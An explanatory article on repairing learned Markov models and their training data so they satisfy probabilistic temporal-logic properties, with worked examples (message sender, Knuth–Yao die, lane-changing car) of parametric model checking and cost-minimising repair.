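# Model repair and data repair: changing a learned model or its training data until it satisfies a logical safety property

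## What it means to repair a learned model

Model repair and data repair are methods for correcting a model learned from data when it fails a formally stated requirement, called the *property* and written φ. Model repair changes the model's parameters, while data repair changes the training data and learns the model again. Both methods look for the smallest change after which an algorithm can confirm that the property holds. They were first developed for Markov models, which describe a system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks.

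In an early example, *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models*, Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues (2016) learned a seven-state controller from step-by-step traces of simulated driving in which a car comes up behind a slower one. They then required the car to slow down at some point with a probability above 0.8, but the learned controller did so with a probability of only about 0.18. The learning had worked as intended, because its objective was to fit the traces and did not include the 0.8 bound.

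### Markov chains learned from traces

The controller is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. It is written M = (S, s₀, P, L), where S is a finite set of states, s₀ is the initial state, and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. The probabilities out of each state sum to 1. L labels each state with the basic facts that hold there. In the car's chain, S0 is the initial state, S1 and S2 represent moving towards the left or the right lane, S3 staying in lane at the same speed, S4 staying in lane at reduced speed, and S5 and S6 the completed lane changes. S4 has the label *reducedSpeed*, and S5 and S6 both have the label *changedLane*, so a requirement can refer to a changed lane without listing state numbers.

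The next state depends only on the current one. If it matters how the car reached S1, the designer has to add states that record it.

In this kind of learning the designer supplies the states and labels, and the data supply the probabilities. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the probabilities under which the observed traces were most likely. Write nᵢⱼ for the number of times that state j follows state i in the traces. The probability of the traces is then a product in which each pᵢⱼ appears nᵢⱼ times, and its logarithm is the sum of the terms nᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ. As *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Markov Chains* (2008), a university course note, points out, maximising this sum with no constraint gives nonsense, because every probability grows without limit. Once each row has to sum to 1, the solution is

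p̂ᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ₁ + nᵢ₂ + … + nᵢₘ),

where m is the number of states. In words: count the departures from state i, and take the share of them that went to j.

The lecture slides for PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, include a chain small enough to work through by hand. In it, a device tries to send a message. At each step in the trying state, it succeeds with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01, and stays in that state with probability 0.01. Suppose these probabilities came from an invented log of 1,000 transitions from the trying state: 980 to success, 10 to failure and 10 back to the trying state. Dividing each count by 1,000 gives the three probabilities.

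With enough data, the estimates converge on the true probabilities, provided that the system keeps returning to the state in question. With limited data, a rare transition may never occur in the traces and so get probability zero, which can make a state that the real system reaches unreachable in the model. Small errors can also add up along a path. For example, a state might repeat itself with probability 0.998 and have two exits, one good and one bad, each with probability 0.001, so that the good outcome has an overall probability of one half. If the good exit is estimated at 0.0005 and the bad one at 0.0015, the probability of the good outcome drops to one quarter, although each estimate is off by only 0.0005. A chain can therefore match its source closely at every step and still be badly wrong about where the system ends up, which is what most safety requirements concern.

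A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds actions to a Markov chain. In each state a controller picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state, written P(s′ | s, a). An MDP may also have a reward function R, which gives each state a number. *Model, Data and Reward Repair* (Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, 2018) uses an MDP for a car that has to pass a van. In most states the car can move forward or change to the left or right lane. A *policy* is a rule that picks the action in each state, and fixing one turns the MDP back into a Markov chain. The optimal policy has the largest expected total reward. The transition probabilities of an MDP can also be estimated by counting, with one set of counts for each action. Rewards can't be counted from a log, so the 2018 paper infers them from an expert's behaviour, a technique known as inverse reinforcement learning.

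### Stating and checking a property

Requirements on such models need a language that covers both time and probability. The usual one is *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL). Its central construction, which the PRISM manual describes in *The P operator*, puts a bound on the probability that the future course of the system meets a given condition. Three examples show how to read it:

- `P>0.99 [ F (changedLane or reducedSpeed) ]`: with a probability above 0.99, the car will sooner or later change lane or slow down.
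- `P>0.8 [ F reducedSpeed ]`: with a probability above 0.8, the car will sooner or later slow down.
- `P<0.1 [ F<=100 num_errors > 5 ]`: the probability that the system has more than five errors at some point within the first 100 steps is below 0.1.

The third comes from the PRISM manual. F stands for "eventually", and PCTL defines it using a more general operator, U, which stands for "until". The formula `a U b` holds on a path if b becomes true at some point and a is true at every step before that. Another operator, X, means "in the next step". A state s satisfies a formula P∼p [ψ], where ∼ is one of <, ≤, > and ≥, exactly when the total probability of the paths from s that satisfy ψ stands in that relation to p.

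The 2016 work describes the lane-changing formula as a safety property, but under the stricter definitions used in verification it is a liveness property. A safety property states that something bad never happens, while a liveness property states that something good eventually does. A car that follows the slow one for ten minutes before braking still satisfies "eventually", and Ghosh and colleagues note in the 2018 paper that a real controller would need versions with a time limit.

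*Model checking* tests algorithmically whether a model satisfies such a formula. The user supplies a property and a precise description of the model. If the property contains a bound, the answer is true or false. PRISM also accepts the open form `P=? [ F "error" ]` and then returns the probability. In ordinary model checking, without probabilities, a negative answer comes with a *counterexample*, a behaviour of the system that violates the property. One path is seldom enough to show that a probability bound is violated, because a system with a low probability of failure can still fail on a single run.

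Suppose we require that the message gets through before any failure with probability at least 0.99, written `P>=0.99 [ !fail U succ ]`, where the exclamation mark means "not". Let x be the probability of this from the trying state. The device can succeed at once, with probability 0.98, or stay in the trying state, with probability 0.01, and try again. So x = 0.98 + 0.01x, which gives x = 98/99, or about 0.9899. This is just below the required 0.99, so the property is false. For larger chains, the checker solves one such equation for each state. The result covers every path, including the infinitely many that differ only in how long the device waits, whereas testing covers only sample runs. For an MDP, the checker must also consider the possible policies. A lower bound on a probability must hold for the policy that minimizes it, and an upper bound for the policy that maximizes it.

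PRISM and another program, Storm, are still the leading tools for this work, according to *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026). Both tools check only the model they are given, so their results don't show whether that model resembles the real car or network.

### From a failed check to a repair

Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues put learning and checking together into one procedure. In the form that the 2018 paper gives it, it runs as follows:

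1. Learn a model M from the data D, without regard to φ.
2. Check whether M satisfies φ. If it does, output M.
3. If it does not, look for the least change to M's transition probabilities, or to its rewards, that makes φ true. If there is one, output the changed model.
4. If no permitted change to the model works, look for the least change to D after which a newly learned model satisfies φ. If there is one, output that model.
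5. Otherwise, report that these repairs cannot make the learned model satisfy φ.

The 2016 case study applies the first four steps to the car. The learned chain meets the first of the three requirements above without repair. It fails the second, but shifting two groups of transition probabilities corrects this. It also fails a further requirement, that the car should slow down with a probability *below* 0.1. No permitted change to the chain can satisfy that requirement, so Ghosh and colleagues turn to the data. No car could satisfy both the second requirement and this one, which are exercises for the procedure rather than a specification anyone would want for a vehicle.

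The 2018 paper gives exact definitions. Let ML be the learning procedure, so that M = ML(D), and let the sign ⊨ mean "satisfies".

| Problem | What may change | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Model repair | transition probabilities P | Given M, φ and a set Feas_P of permitted models, find M′ in Feas_P such that M′ ⊨ φ and cost(M, M′) is as small as possible |
| Reward repair | reward function R | Given M, φ and a set Feas_R of permitted models, find M′ in Feas_R such that M′ ⊨ φ and cost(M, M′) is as small as possible |
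| Data repair | training data D | Given D, φ and a set Feas_D of permitted data sets, find D′ in Feas_D such that ML(D′) ⊨ φ and cost(D, D′) is as small as possible |

Each definition includes a property that the repaired model must satisfy and a cost that measures how far the repair departs from the learned model or the original data. A common cost for model repair is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and a common cost for data repair is the number of records dropped. Without a cost, a controller that brakes in every situation would be an acceptable repair when the property requires the car to slow down.

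The permitted set defines which changes a repair may make. In model repair, it contains only models with the same possible transitions as M, so a repair can make a transition less likely but cannot remove it or add a new one. The user may also limit the size of each change or allow changes only in some states. A state is *controllable* if the repair may change its outgoing probabilities. A problem is *feasible* if at least one permitted change makes the model satisfy the property, so feasibility depends on the permitted set as well as on the model and the property.

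This also explains how data repair can succeed where model repair has failed. Dropping records and refitting by maximum likelihood only changes the numbers in the chain's transition matrix. If model repair were free to change the whole matrix, it could reach almost all of the same chains, except those in which some transition has disappeared. In the car example, data repair can reach chains that model repair cannot, because the model repair had only two parameters to adjust, while dropping a record can change any probability that the record helped to estimate.

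The message sender needs only a small repair of either kind. If model repair may move probability between failure and success, moving 0.0001 from failure to success makes the probability that the message gets through before any failure 0.9801 / 0.99, which is exactly 0.99. For data repair, deleting one of the ten failure records changes the estimate of that probability to 980/989, or about 0.991. The property holds in both cases.

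But neither step has made the device more reliable. If the probabilities are settings that an engineer can alter, the repaired model specifies how to set the device. If they describe a noisy channel that nobody controls, the repaired model is a less accurate description of it. Similarly, deleting a record improves the model if the record was corrupt but makes it less accurate if the recorded failure happened. Ghosh and colleagues consider the first case for both kinds of repair. Their chain is a controller that its designers can change, and they introduce data repair as a remedy for noisy data. The definitions leave it to whoever chooses the permitted set to decide which case applies.

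### Where the idea comes from

Model repair began because model checkers could show that a design was faulty but, according to the abstract of a 1999 article by Buccafurri and colleagues, could not precisely locate the error or suggest a correction. Engineers read the counterexample, changed the design by hand and ran the checker again. Attie and colleagues describe model repair as the attempt to automate this cycle as far as possible, and trace it to that article, *Enhancing Model Checking in Verification by AI Techniques*.

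The models in that work have states and transitions but no probabilities. A repair is a set of transitions to add and delete, and a yes-or-no function decides which sets are admissible, much as the permitted set does in the later definitions. A shorter account, *Combining Abduction and Model Checking Techniques for Repair of Concurrent Programs*, gives the example of a program in which two processes must never write to the same shared variable at the same time, but one wrong assignment lets them do so. Even if the search considers only single faults in the assignments to the control variables, there are up to 72 candidate corrections, each of which needs its own run of the model checker. Buccafurri and colleagues use the counterexample to reduce the list to 15. If the faulty behaviour never executes the line that a correction would change, the correction cannot prevent that behaviour and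 is discarded. The method stops when it finds a correction that works and does not rank corrections.

Twelve years later, Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues (2011), in *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems*, applied repair to Markov models and added a cost function. Their method keeps every transition and adjusts only the probabilities, whereas the earlier one added and deleted transitions. This makes repair a continuous optimisation problem instead of a search through a list. The paper also introduced controllable states, and one of its case studies shows why they are needed. In an attack on the servers that translate internet names into addresses, an intruder tries to plant a false address by guessing identification numbers. The server's operator can widen the range of numbers to be guessed but can't control how popular a name is or how many legitimate requests arrive, so a repair that altered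 those rates would be useless.

Experts wrote the models in that paper by hand, from their knowledge of the protocols. Between 2016 and 2018, Ghosh and colleagues applied the method to learned models. When a model is learned from data, the data set can be repaired as well as the model. If the model is an MDP with a learned reward, the reward can also be repaired.

### Repair after training or constraints during training

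An older alternative to repair is to build the requirement into training, so that the algorithm looks for the best fit only among models that meet it. Ghosh and colleagues list earlier work that did this with constraints on size, monotonicity (a higher input must never lower the output) and the order of events, and say that to the best of their knowledge nobody had done it for temporal logic. One known approach is to combine the model and the formula into a single larger model, but they avoid it because the number of states tends to grow steeply, often exponentially.

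Two other methods for MDPs are closely related to repair. *Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy, so it can't help when that policy is unsafe, which is the case reward repair addresses. *Constrained policy optimisation* trains a policy under limits on the expected value of some extra cost. Ghosh and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which accepts logical formulas, though the simplest safety properties can also be written as expected costs. For example, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is the expected value of a cost of 1 incurred only on the first entry. Formulas about the order of events are harder to express as expected costs.

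Repair after training requires no changes to the learning algorithm or the model checker, and it adds work only if the check fails. Model repair can proceed even when the original data are no longer available. Repair also leaves a record of what had to change and by how much, so a designer can inspect the changes and reject them.

Repair loses some of the model's fit to the data. Among the models that satisfy φ, training under a constraint yields the one that explains the data best, while model repair yields the one nearest to the unconstrained model. A plain sum of squares measures nearness without regard to the evidence behind each number, so changing a probability estimated from ten observations counts as much as making the same change to one estimated from ten thousand. The cost function of Bartocci and colleagues allows a separate weight for each parameter, so a user could penalize changes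 to well-supported estimates more heavily, but would have to choose the weights. Data repair falls between the two approaches because it reruns learning within the search for the smallest change to the data.

Whichever approach is used, an optimiser needs the property as a numerical function of the unknown parameters. The condition M′ ⊨ φ is only true or false, so when it is false, it doesn't indicate how to change the parameters. The 2018 paper identifies this condition as the main bottleneck in model repair. It adopts a solution from Bartocci and colleagues, in which the model checker computes the probability as a formula in the unknown parameters.

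## Turning a logical property into an equation over the model's parameters

To turn a property into a formula that an optimiser can use, Bartocci and colleagues first add the permitted changes to the transition matrix as unknowns. They then compute the probability that the property constrains as a formula f(v), where v is the list of unknowns. A requirement such as "at most b" becomes the inequality f(v) ≤ b.

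### The matrix of unknowns

Let P be the transition matrix of the learned chain, with one row for each state. The method adds a second matrix Z of the same size, so that the repaired chain has the matrix P + Z. Each entry of Z is either zero or a linear combination of the unknowns v₁, v₂ and so on. The controllable states are those whose row in Z has at least one entry that is not zero. Bartocci and colleagues give this example for a chain with three states:

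| From / to | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 0 | v₁ | −v₁ |
| s₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ | v₂ | v₃ | −(v₂ + v₃) |

States s₀ and s₂ are controllable here, but s₁ is not. A positive v₁ makes the move from s₀ to s₁ more likely and the move from s₀ to s₂ less likely by the same amount. State s₂ has three outgoing transitions but only two unknowns, because the first two changes determine the third.

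Every row of Z must sum to 0 so that the rows of P + Z still sum to 1, as the rows of P do. To keep each entry between 0 and 1, the method also requires 0 < P(i, j) + Z(i, j) < 1 for every entry that the repair can change.

A repair may not add or remove transitions, so Z is zero wherever P is zero, and the strict inequalities keep every existing transition above zero. One reason for this rule is that a zero in P may stand for a move that the designer knows to be impossible, and a repair that relied on such a move would be worthless.

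Keeping every transition also avoids a mathematical problem. Suppose the message sender from the previous section succeeds with probability s, fails with probability f and otherwise tries again. It gets its message through before any failure with probability s/(s + f). This is one half whenever s and f are equal and positive, however small they are. If both are zero, the device tries forever, so the true probability is 0, but the formula gives 0/0. Parameter values that keep every transition are called *graph-preserving*. Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2025) note in *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* that with such values the equations for the probabilities always have exactly one solution.

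This condition can make a problem infeasible. Suppose the repair of the message sender may move probability v to success from retrying instead of from failing. The probability of getting through becomes (0.98 + v)/(0.99 + v). This reaches the required 0.99 only if v is at least 0.01, which is the whole probability of retrying. The retry transition would disappear, so this choice of Z permits no repair.

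The largest entry of Z, in absolute value, limits how far any single transition probability can move. Ghosh and colleagues describe it as a limit on the change in the probability of any path, but a path's probability can change by more. If two successive transitions each go from 0.5 to 0.6, no entry of Z exceeds 0.1, but the probability of taking both rises by 0.11, from 0.25 to 0.36.

The matrix P + Z defines a *parametric Markov chain*, a Markov chain in which some transition probabilities are expressions in unknowns. Daws and, independently, Lanotte and colleagues introduced these models, according to *Parametric Markov Chains* (2017). Replacing the unknowns with numbers gives an ordinary chain, so one parametric chain represents infinitely many ordinary ones. The same unknown may appear in several rows, so that the transition probabilities out of those states change together.

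### From paths to a rational function

The next step restates the property as a question about reaching a target. For the formula `a U b`, the targets are the states where b holds. Any state where neither a nor b holds becomes a dead end, since a path that enters it has already violated the formula. In the message sender, success is the target and failure is the dead end. This treatment covers formulas with a single probability bound. Formulas with one bound nested inside another need more work, and Daws's result, which Bartocci and colleagues rely on, does not cover them.

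Three rules then give the probability of reaching the target:

- **Sequence.** If a path takes one transition with probability x and then another with probability y, multiply them: xy.
- **Choice.** If two different sets of paths lead to the target, add their probabilities: x + y. No path may belong to both sets, or it would count twice.
- **Loop.** If the chain can return to the same state with probability x, it may go round no times, once, twice and so on. These possibilities contribute 1 + x + x² + …, which equals 1/(1 − x) when x is below 1.

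A small chain in Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, needs two of the three. From state s₁ the chain moves to s₂ with probability x and otherwise to a dead end. From s₂ it returns to s₁ with probability y and otherwise reaches the target. A successful path goes from s₁ to s₂, makes any number of round trips, each with probability yx, and then leaves for the target. By the rules for sequences and loops, the probability is

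x · 1/(1 − xy) · (1 − y) = x(1 − y)/(1 − xy).

The formula above also follows from the equations that an ordinary model checker solves, with x and y kept as symbols instead of numbers. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of reaching the target from the two states, then p₁ = x·p₂ and p₂ = y·p₁ + (1 − y). Substituting the second equation into the first gives p₁ = xy·p₁ + x(1 − y), and solving for p₁ gives the formula.

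The calculation uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. So when the transition probabilities are polynomials in the unknowns, as they are in P + Z, the result is a *rational function*, meaning one polynomial divided by another.

### State elimination

For a larger chain, listing the paths by hand is not practical. *State elimination* applies the same rules to one state at a time. Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, set it out in roughly this form:

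1. Keep the initial state, the targets and the states from which a target is reachable. Ignore the rest, since they contribute nothing.
2. Choose a state s that is neither initial nor a target. If s has a transition to itself with probability x, delete that transition and divide all the others out of s by 1 − x.
3. For every state r that leads to s and every state t that follows s, add P(r, s) · P(s, t) to the probability of going directly from r to t. Then delete s.
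4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the initial state and the targets remain. If the initial state now has a transition to itself, remove it as in step 2.
5. Add up the probabilities of the remaining transitions from the initial state to the targets.

Step 2 applies the loop rule. Step 3 applies the sequence rule when it multiplies and the choice rule when it adds. Neither step changes the probability of reaching a target from the remaining states.

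Deleting a state corresponds to removing one variable from the equations, so the procedure is essentially Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. States can be deleted in any order without changing the value of the final function, but the order affects how large the intermediate expressions become, and their size is the main obstacle when there are many unknowns.

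### The Knuth–Yao die

Bartocci and colleagues illustrate the method with an algorithm by Knuth and Yao that simulates a six-sided die by tossing a coin. The chain has seven states in which the coin is tossed and six final states, one for each face. With a fair coin, each face comes up with probability 1/6. The property `P<=0.125 [ F die=1 ]` requires face 1 to come up with probability at most 1/8, so the fair die violates it.

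Only three of the tossing states matter for face 1. Let a be the probability that the first toss leads from the initial state 0 to state 1, b the probability that the second toss leads from state 1 to state 3, and c the probability that the third toss then gives face 1. If the third toss goes the other way, the chain returns to state 1 and repeats the second toss. If the first or second toss goes the other way, the chain can no longer reach face 1.

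Start the elimination with state 3. Its only predecessor is state 1, which now gets a direct transition to face 1 with probability bc and a transition to itself with probability b(1 − c). Removing that loop changes the probability of going from state 1 to face 1 to bc/(1 − b(1 − c)). Eliminating state 1 multiplies this by a, so

f(a, b, c) = abc/(1 − b(1 − c)).

For a fair coin this is (1/8)/(3/4) = 1/6, as it should be.

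Now suppose that the repair has to use one coin for all three tosses, with the same side leading towards face 1 each time. Then a = b = c = x, and the requirement is

x³/(1 − x + x²) ≤ 1/8.

The denominator is always positive, so multiplying out gives 8x³ − x² + x − 1 ≤ 0. The left side increases with x and crosses zero at about 0.4547, so the coin's probability of landing on that side has to drop from 0.5 to about 0.4547. Rounding matters because at exactly 0.4547 the probability of face 1 is about 0.125005, which is slightly too high, while 0.4546 gives about 0.1249. A repaired model should therefore go through the model checker again with the rounded numbers it will use.

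With a separate coin for each toss there are many solutions. If only one toss may change, the inequality gives these limits:

| Toss changed | Requirement | Must fall from 0.5 to |
|---|---|---|
| First | a/3 ≤ 1/8 | 0.375 |
| Second | b/(4 − 2b) ≤ 1/8 | 0.4 |
| Third | c/(2 + 2c) ≤ 1/8 | about 0.333 |

The second toss needs the smallest change because lowering b also makes returning for another attempt less useful. Lowering c has the opposite side effect because it sends the chain back to state 1 more often. Choosing among these solutions and the many that change several tosses at once requires a cost function.

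How the tosses share an unknown also matters. In Bartocci and colleagues' inequality, the three probabilities are ½ + v₁, ½ + v₂ and ½ − v₃. Because of the minus sign, setting all three unknowns equal means the third toss must land on the opposite side of the coin from the first two. Then a = b = x and c = 1 − x, and the function simplifies to x²/(1 + x). x must fall to about 0.4215 to bring this down to 1/8. The change is larger than before because lowering x now makes the third toss more likely to give face 1.

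It may not be clear in advance whether to raise or lower an unknown. In another chain from Junges and colleagues, the first step leads to state s₁ with probability p and to s₂ otherwise. Each of these states leads to the other with probability q. Otherwise, s₁ leads to the target and s₂ to a dead end. State elimination gives (p + q − pq)/(1 + q) for the probability of reaching the target. Its derivative with respect to q has the same sign as 1 − 2p, so raising q increases the probability when p is below one half and decreases it when p is above one half.

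### Time limits, rewards and actions

A time limit removes the need for the loop rule, because a path can go around the loop only a limited number of times. In the die, face 1 comes up within three tosses with probability abc, and within five tosses with probability abc(1 + b(1 − c)). For a fair coin, these probabilities are 1/8 and 5/32, so the die meets the bound of 1/8 for three tosses but not for five.

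In general, the program starts with a list that has 1 for each target state and 0 for every other state. It makes the target states absorbing, so that a path that arrives early still counts, and multiplies the list by the transition matrix once for each step allowed. When the entries of the matrix are polynomials, so is the result, and its degree can grow with the time limit. Junges and colleagues prefer this method to copying the chain for every time step and eliminating the copies, because copying creates many states that then have to be removed.

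Expected rewards lead to similar equations. If state s has reward r(s), the expected total collected before reaching the target is r(s) plus the average of the totals for the next states, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose each attempt to send the message has reward 1 and the sender tries again with probability x. The expected number of attempts e then satisfies e = 1 + x·e, so e = 1/(1 − x), or about 1.01 for x = 0.01. During state elimination, the same multiplications and additions transfer a deleted state's reward to its predecessors. The target, here either outcome of the attempt, must be reached with probability 1; otherwise, Junges and colleagues set the expected reward to infinity.

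An MDP has no single function f(v), because the probability depends on the policy. In an example from the same paper, the only choice is in the initial state. The first action leads to the target with probability 1 − p and to an intermediate state with probability p. From the intermediate state, the chain reaches the target with probability q and a dead end otherwise. The second action leads straight to the target. The probability of reaching the target is therefore 1 − p + pq under the first action and 1 under the second.

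Suppose the requirement is a probability above 0.8, and p and q are both one half. The first action gives 0.75 and the second gives 1, so only the policy that chooses the second action meets the requirement. Junges and colleagues call a property *angelic* if it has to hold for some policy and *demonic* if it has to hold for all of them.

A safety guarantee normally needs the demonic version, because the model doesn't determine which actions will occur. The environment may make the choices, for example when they represent the order in which several programs run. Even if the controller makes them, a later change to its reward can lead it to a different policy. A repair of the example must therefore make p(1 − q) less than 0.2, even though the second action is already safe. If the policy is permanently fixed, one function is enough.

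Writing one inequality for each policy quickly becomes impractical. Ten states with three actions each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies that pick one fixed action per state. Instead, we can introduce an unknown xₛ for the probability at each state s. For an upper bound, xₛ is 1 at the target, no xₛ is negative, and for every action xₛ must be at least the weighted average of the values at the next states. Values that meet these conditions are never smaller than the true probabilities under any policy, so if the value at the initial state is at most b, the bound holds for all policies. This needs only one inequality for each state and action, but it adds an unknown for every state to the optimisation problem.

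### Software for the calculation

Bartocci and colleagues used PARAM, a program built for parametric Markov models. The user writes the model in an extended version of PRISM's language and marks some quantities as parameters, and PARAM returns the rational function. Daws's original method first built one long expression describing all successful paths and then evaluated it. PARAM instead attaches rational functions to the transitions as it eliminates states (*Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis*, 2012), which avoids an intermediate expression that could be too large to handle. It also merges equivalent states before eliminating any. *Synthesis for PCTL in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2011) reports that PARAM handles time limits and expected rewards. PARAM's *User Manual* lists MDPs among the models version 2 accepts.

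PRISM later adopted these techniques. According to the *Parametric Model Checking* page of its manual, the user leaves a model constant undefined and gives a range for it on the command line. The result divides the parameter ranges into boxes and assigns each box a rational function or a truth value. The page doesn't list time-limited properties among those the parametric mode supports.

PRISM returns exact functions for Markov chains, but its truth values are not proofs. It tests only the corners of each box and, by default, five random points inside, so it could miss a violation elsewhere. The same limitation applies to all its parametric results for MDPs. A repair can use the exact function for a chain directly, but for an MDP it is safer to substitute the chosen parameter values into the model and run an ordinary check.

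Storm can return the function too. It can also directly search for parameter values that satisfy the property, prove that all values in a given region satisfy it, or divide a region into parts that satisfy it, parts that violate it and parts that remain undecided. It generally assumes that the parameter values are graph-preserving.

The documentation for Storm uses the example of a protocol that sends a file over two unreliable channels and resends lost pieces. The probability that the sender ends in an error state must be at most 0.01, and each channel's reliability can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Storm reduces the chain from 135 states to 43 and finds that a reliability of 0.85 for both channels gives an error probability of about 0.0033, well below the limit. The search doesn't use the channels' present reliabilities, so its answer may not be the smallest change to them.

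## Model repair: finding the smallest change that satisfies the property

Once the property is a formula f(v) and the permitted changes are the entries of a matrix Z, model repair becomes a standard optimisation problem. Bartocci and colleagues state it in this form:

- minimise g(v)
- subject to f(v) ∼ b
- and 0 < P(i, j) + Z(i, j) < 1 for every entry that the repair can change.

Here g(v) is the cost of the change. This is a *nonlinear programme* because f is generally nonlinear. Any v that meets all the conditions gives a chain that satisfies φ, and the one with the lowest cost gives the repair.

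### Choosing the cost

The usual cost is a weighted sum of squares, g(v) = w₁v₁² + … + wᵣvᵣ², with a positive weight for each unknown. Because the changes are squared, one large change has a higher cost than several small ones that add up to the same amount. With weights of 1, changing one probability by 0.1 has a cost of 0.01, while changing two by 0.05 each has a total cost of 0.005. An optimiser therefore tends to spread a repair over several unknowns. Bartocci and colleagues require the cost to be differentiable, so it cannot be a count of the changed transitions.

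The die from the previous section shows the effect of the weights. The property to satisfy limits the probability of face 1 to 1/8, and each of the three tosses may use a different coin. Bartocci and colleagues solve the problem for two sets of weights. The table gives the probability that each toss leads toward face 1, which is 0.5 before the repair.

| Weights for the three tosses | First toss | Second toss | Third toss |
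|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.458 | 0.444 | 0.470 |
| 10, 5, 1 | 0.488 | 0.466 | 0.394 |

With equal weights, the second toss changes most because it has the greatest effect on f. The total cost is about 0.0058, compared with 0.01 for changing the second toss alone. With weights of 10, 5 and 1, most of the change moves to the third toss, which has the lowest weight. Both repairs give face 1 a probability just below 1/8.

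Control engineers solve a similar problem when they design feedback for a linear system. They choose a matrix K that minimises a quadratic cost, and the system then evolves according to A + KB instead of A. Bartocci and colleagues point out that Z plays the same role as KB. But the standard design tools can't constrain each row of Z to sum to zero, and they bring in the desired behaviour only after K is fixed. Model repair handles both as constraints in a single optimisation.

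### Local and global solutions

Bartocci and colleagues solve the programme with Ipopt, an open-source package for large nonlinear problems. Such a solver starts from one point, usually v = 0 (no change), and improves it step by step. It stops at a *local minimum*, a permitted v where the cost function is no higher than at any permitted v nearby. A *global minimum* is a permitted v with the lowest cost function value overall.

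The two can differ because the values that satisfy the property may form separate regions. Suppose a property with one unknown, v, holds when v is at most −0.2 or at least 0.1. A search that moves left stops at −0.2, although 0.1 would also work at a quarter of the cost. A local minimum such as −0.2 still satisfies φ, but it may not be the smallest repair. In the 2018 paper, Ghosh and colleagues define repair as the change of least cost but describe the solver's result as a "local optimum".

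A search that finds no permitted point shows only that the problem is infeasible near the starting point. Bartocci and colleagues advise either starting again elsewhere or proving that no solution exists. Since every unknown has a limited range, they also suggest checking global optimality with an interval solver such as RealPaver, which divides the ranges into boxes and discards those that cannot contain a solution. This covers the whole range, but the number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of unknowns.

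### Proving that no repair exists

One of Bartocci and colleagues' examples has a single unknown v between −0.5 and 0.5. The probability of reaching either of two target states is

f(v) = (8v² + 2)/(4v² + 3),

and the property requires it to be at most b. The same function can be written as 2 − 4/(4v² + 3), which is smallest at v = 0, where it equals 2/3. Towards either end of the range it approaches 1. The unmodified chain is therefore already the best one available, and no repair can satisfy a bound below 2/3, such as 0.3.

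For functions that are harder to check by inspection, Bartocci and colleagues use *Lagrange duality*. Let h(v) = f(v) − b, so that the property requires h(v) ≤ 0, and let λ be a positive number, called a multiplier. If some permitted v satisfied the property, λh(v) would be zero or negative there, so a positive minimum over all permitted values proves that the problem is infeasible. In the example, the minimum is λ(2/3 − b), which is positive whenever b is below 2/3. Bartocci and colleagues also attach multipliers to the limits on v, which changes the expression to λ₀(2/3 − b) − λ₁. This is still positive for b below 2/3 if λ₀ is large enough compared with λ₁.

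The problem may still be infeasible even if no multipliers give a positive minimum. The proof also needs the true minimum over all permitted values, not just a local one. This minimum is easy to find with one unknown, but with many, finding it can be as hard as solving the original problem.

Duality can also show how close a repair is to the best one. The minimum of g(v) + λh(v) over the permitted values of v is never greater than the value of g at the best repair. If a solver finds a repair whose g(v) is only slightly above this lower bound, further searching can reduce g(v) only slightly.

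### The lane-changing car

In the 2016 case study, the car has to slow down at some point with a probability above 0.8, and the learned chain gives 0.1817. Ghosh and colleagues add two unknowns, p and q, to the chain. PRISM turns the property into the constraint

0.8 < 0.0001(−20000pq + 16700p + 9800q + 1817),

and the cost to minimise is p² + q².

The right-hand side equals 1 − (0.49 − p)(1.67 − 2q), where the product is the probability that the car never slows down. A later patent application, *Systems and Methods for Machine Learning Using a Trusted Model* (Ghosh, Lincoln and Ramamurthy, 2017), lists the kinds of driving trace behind the chain. These suggest that the car starts moving towards the left lane with probability 0.49, towards the right lane with the same probability, and otherwise stays in its lane. It completes a change to the left with probability 0.89 and a change to the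 right with probability 0.78, which add up to 1.67. If it doesn't complete a lane change, it eventually slows down. On this reading, the repair lowers the probability of starting a change in each direction by p and the probability of completing one by q, so the probability of staying in lane at the first step rises by 2p.

At the cheapest repair the two sides of the constraint are equal, because otherwise a slightly smaller change would also do. In addition, p and q must be in the same proportion as their effects on the probability. If they weren't, shifting some of the change from one to the other would lower the cost. This gives

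p/q = (1.67 − 2q)/(0.98 − 2p).

Solving the two equations gives p ≈ 0.36095 and q ≈ 0.06011. At this point, a small increase in p raises the probability about six times as much as the same increase in q, and p is about six times as large as q. The table compares this repair with repairs that use only one unknown.

| Unknowns changed | p | q | Cost p² + q² |
|---|---|---|---|
| q only | 0 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
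| p only | 0.370 | 0 | 0.137 |
| Both | 0.361 | 0.060 | 0.134 |

Between the two single-unknown repairs, the cost falls steadily as p increases to about 0.361 and then rises. The solution therefore has the lowest cost of any repair in which neither unknown is negative.

Ghosh and colleagues solve the problem with AMPL, a language for describing optimisation problems to a solver, and report p = 0.3609 and q = 0.0601. Putting these numbers back into the constraint gives:

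- −20000pq = −433.80
- 16700p = 6027.03
- 9800q = 588.98
- constant term = 1817

The sum is 7999.21, so the probability is 0.79992. The reported repair narrowly fails the property it was computed for because rounding left p and q slightly below the exact solution. Rounding up to p = 0.3610 and q = 0.0602 gives 0.80010, which passes.

More decimal places would not have fully solved the problem, because the exact solution gives a probability of 0.8 and the property requires *more* than 0.8. With a strict bound there is no smallest repair, since it is always possible to move a little closer to 0.8. A designer can avoid this by setting a slightly higher target probability in the optimiser, such as 0.801, and then running the model checker on the rounded chain.

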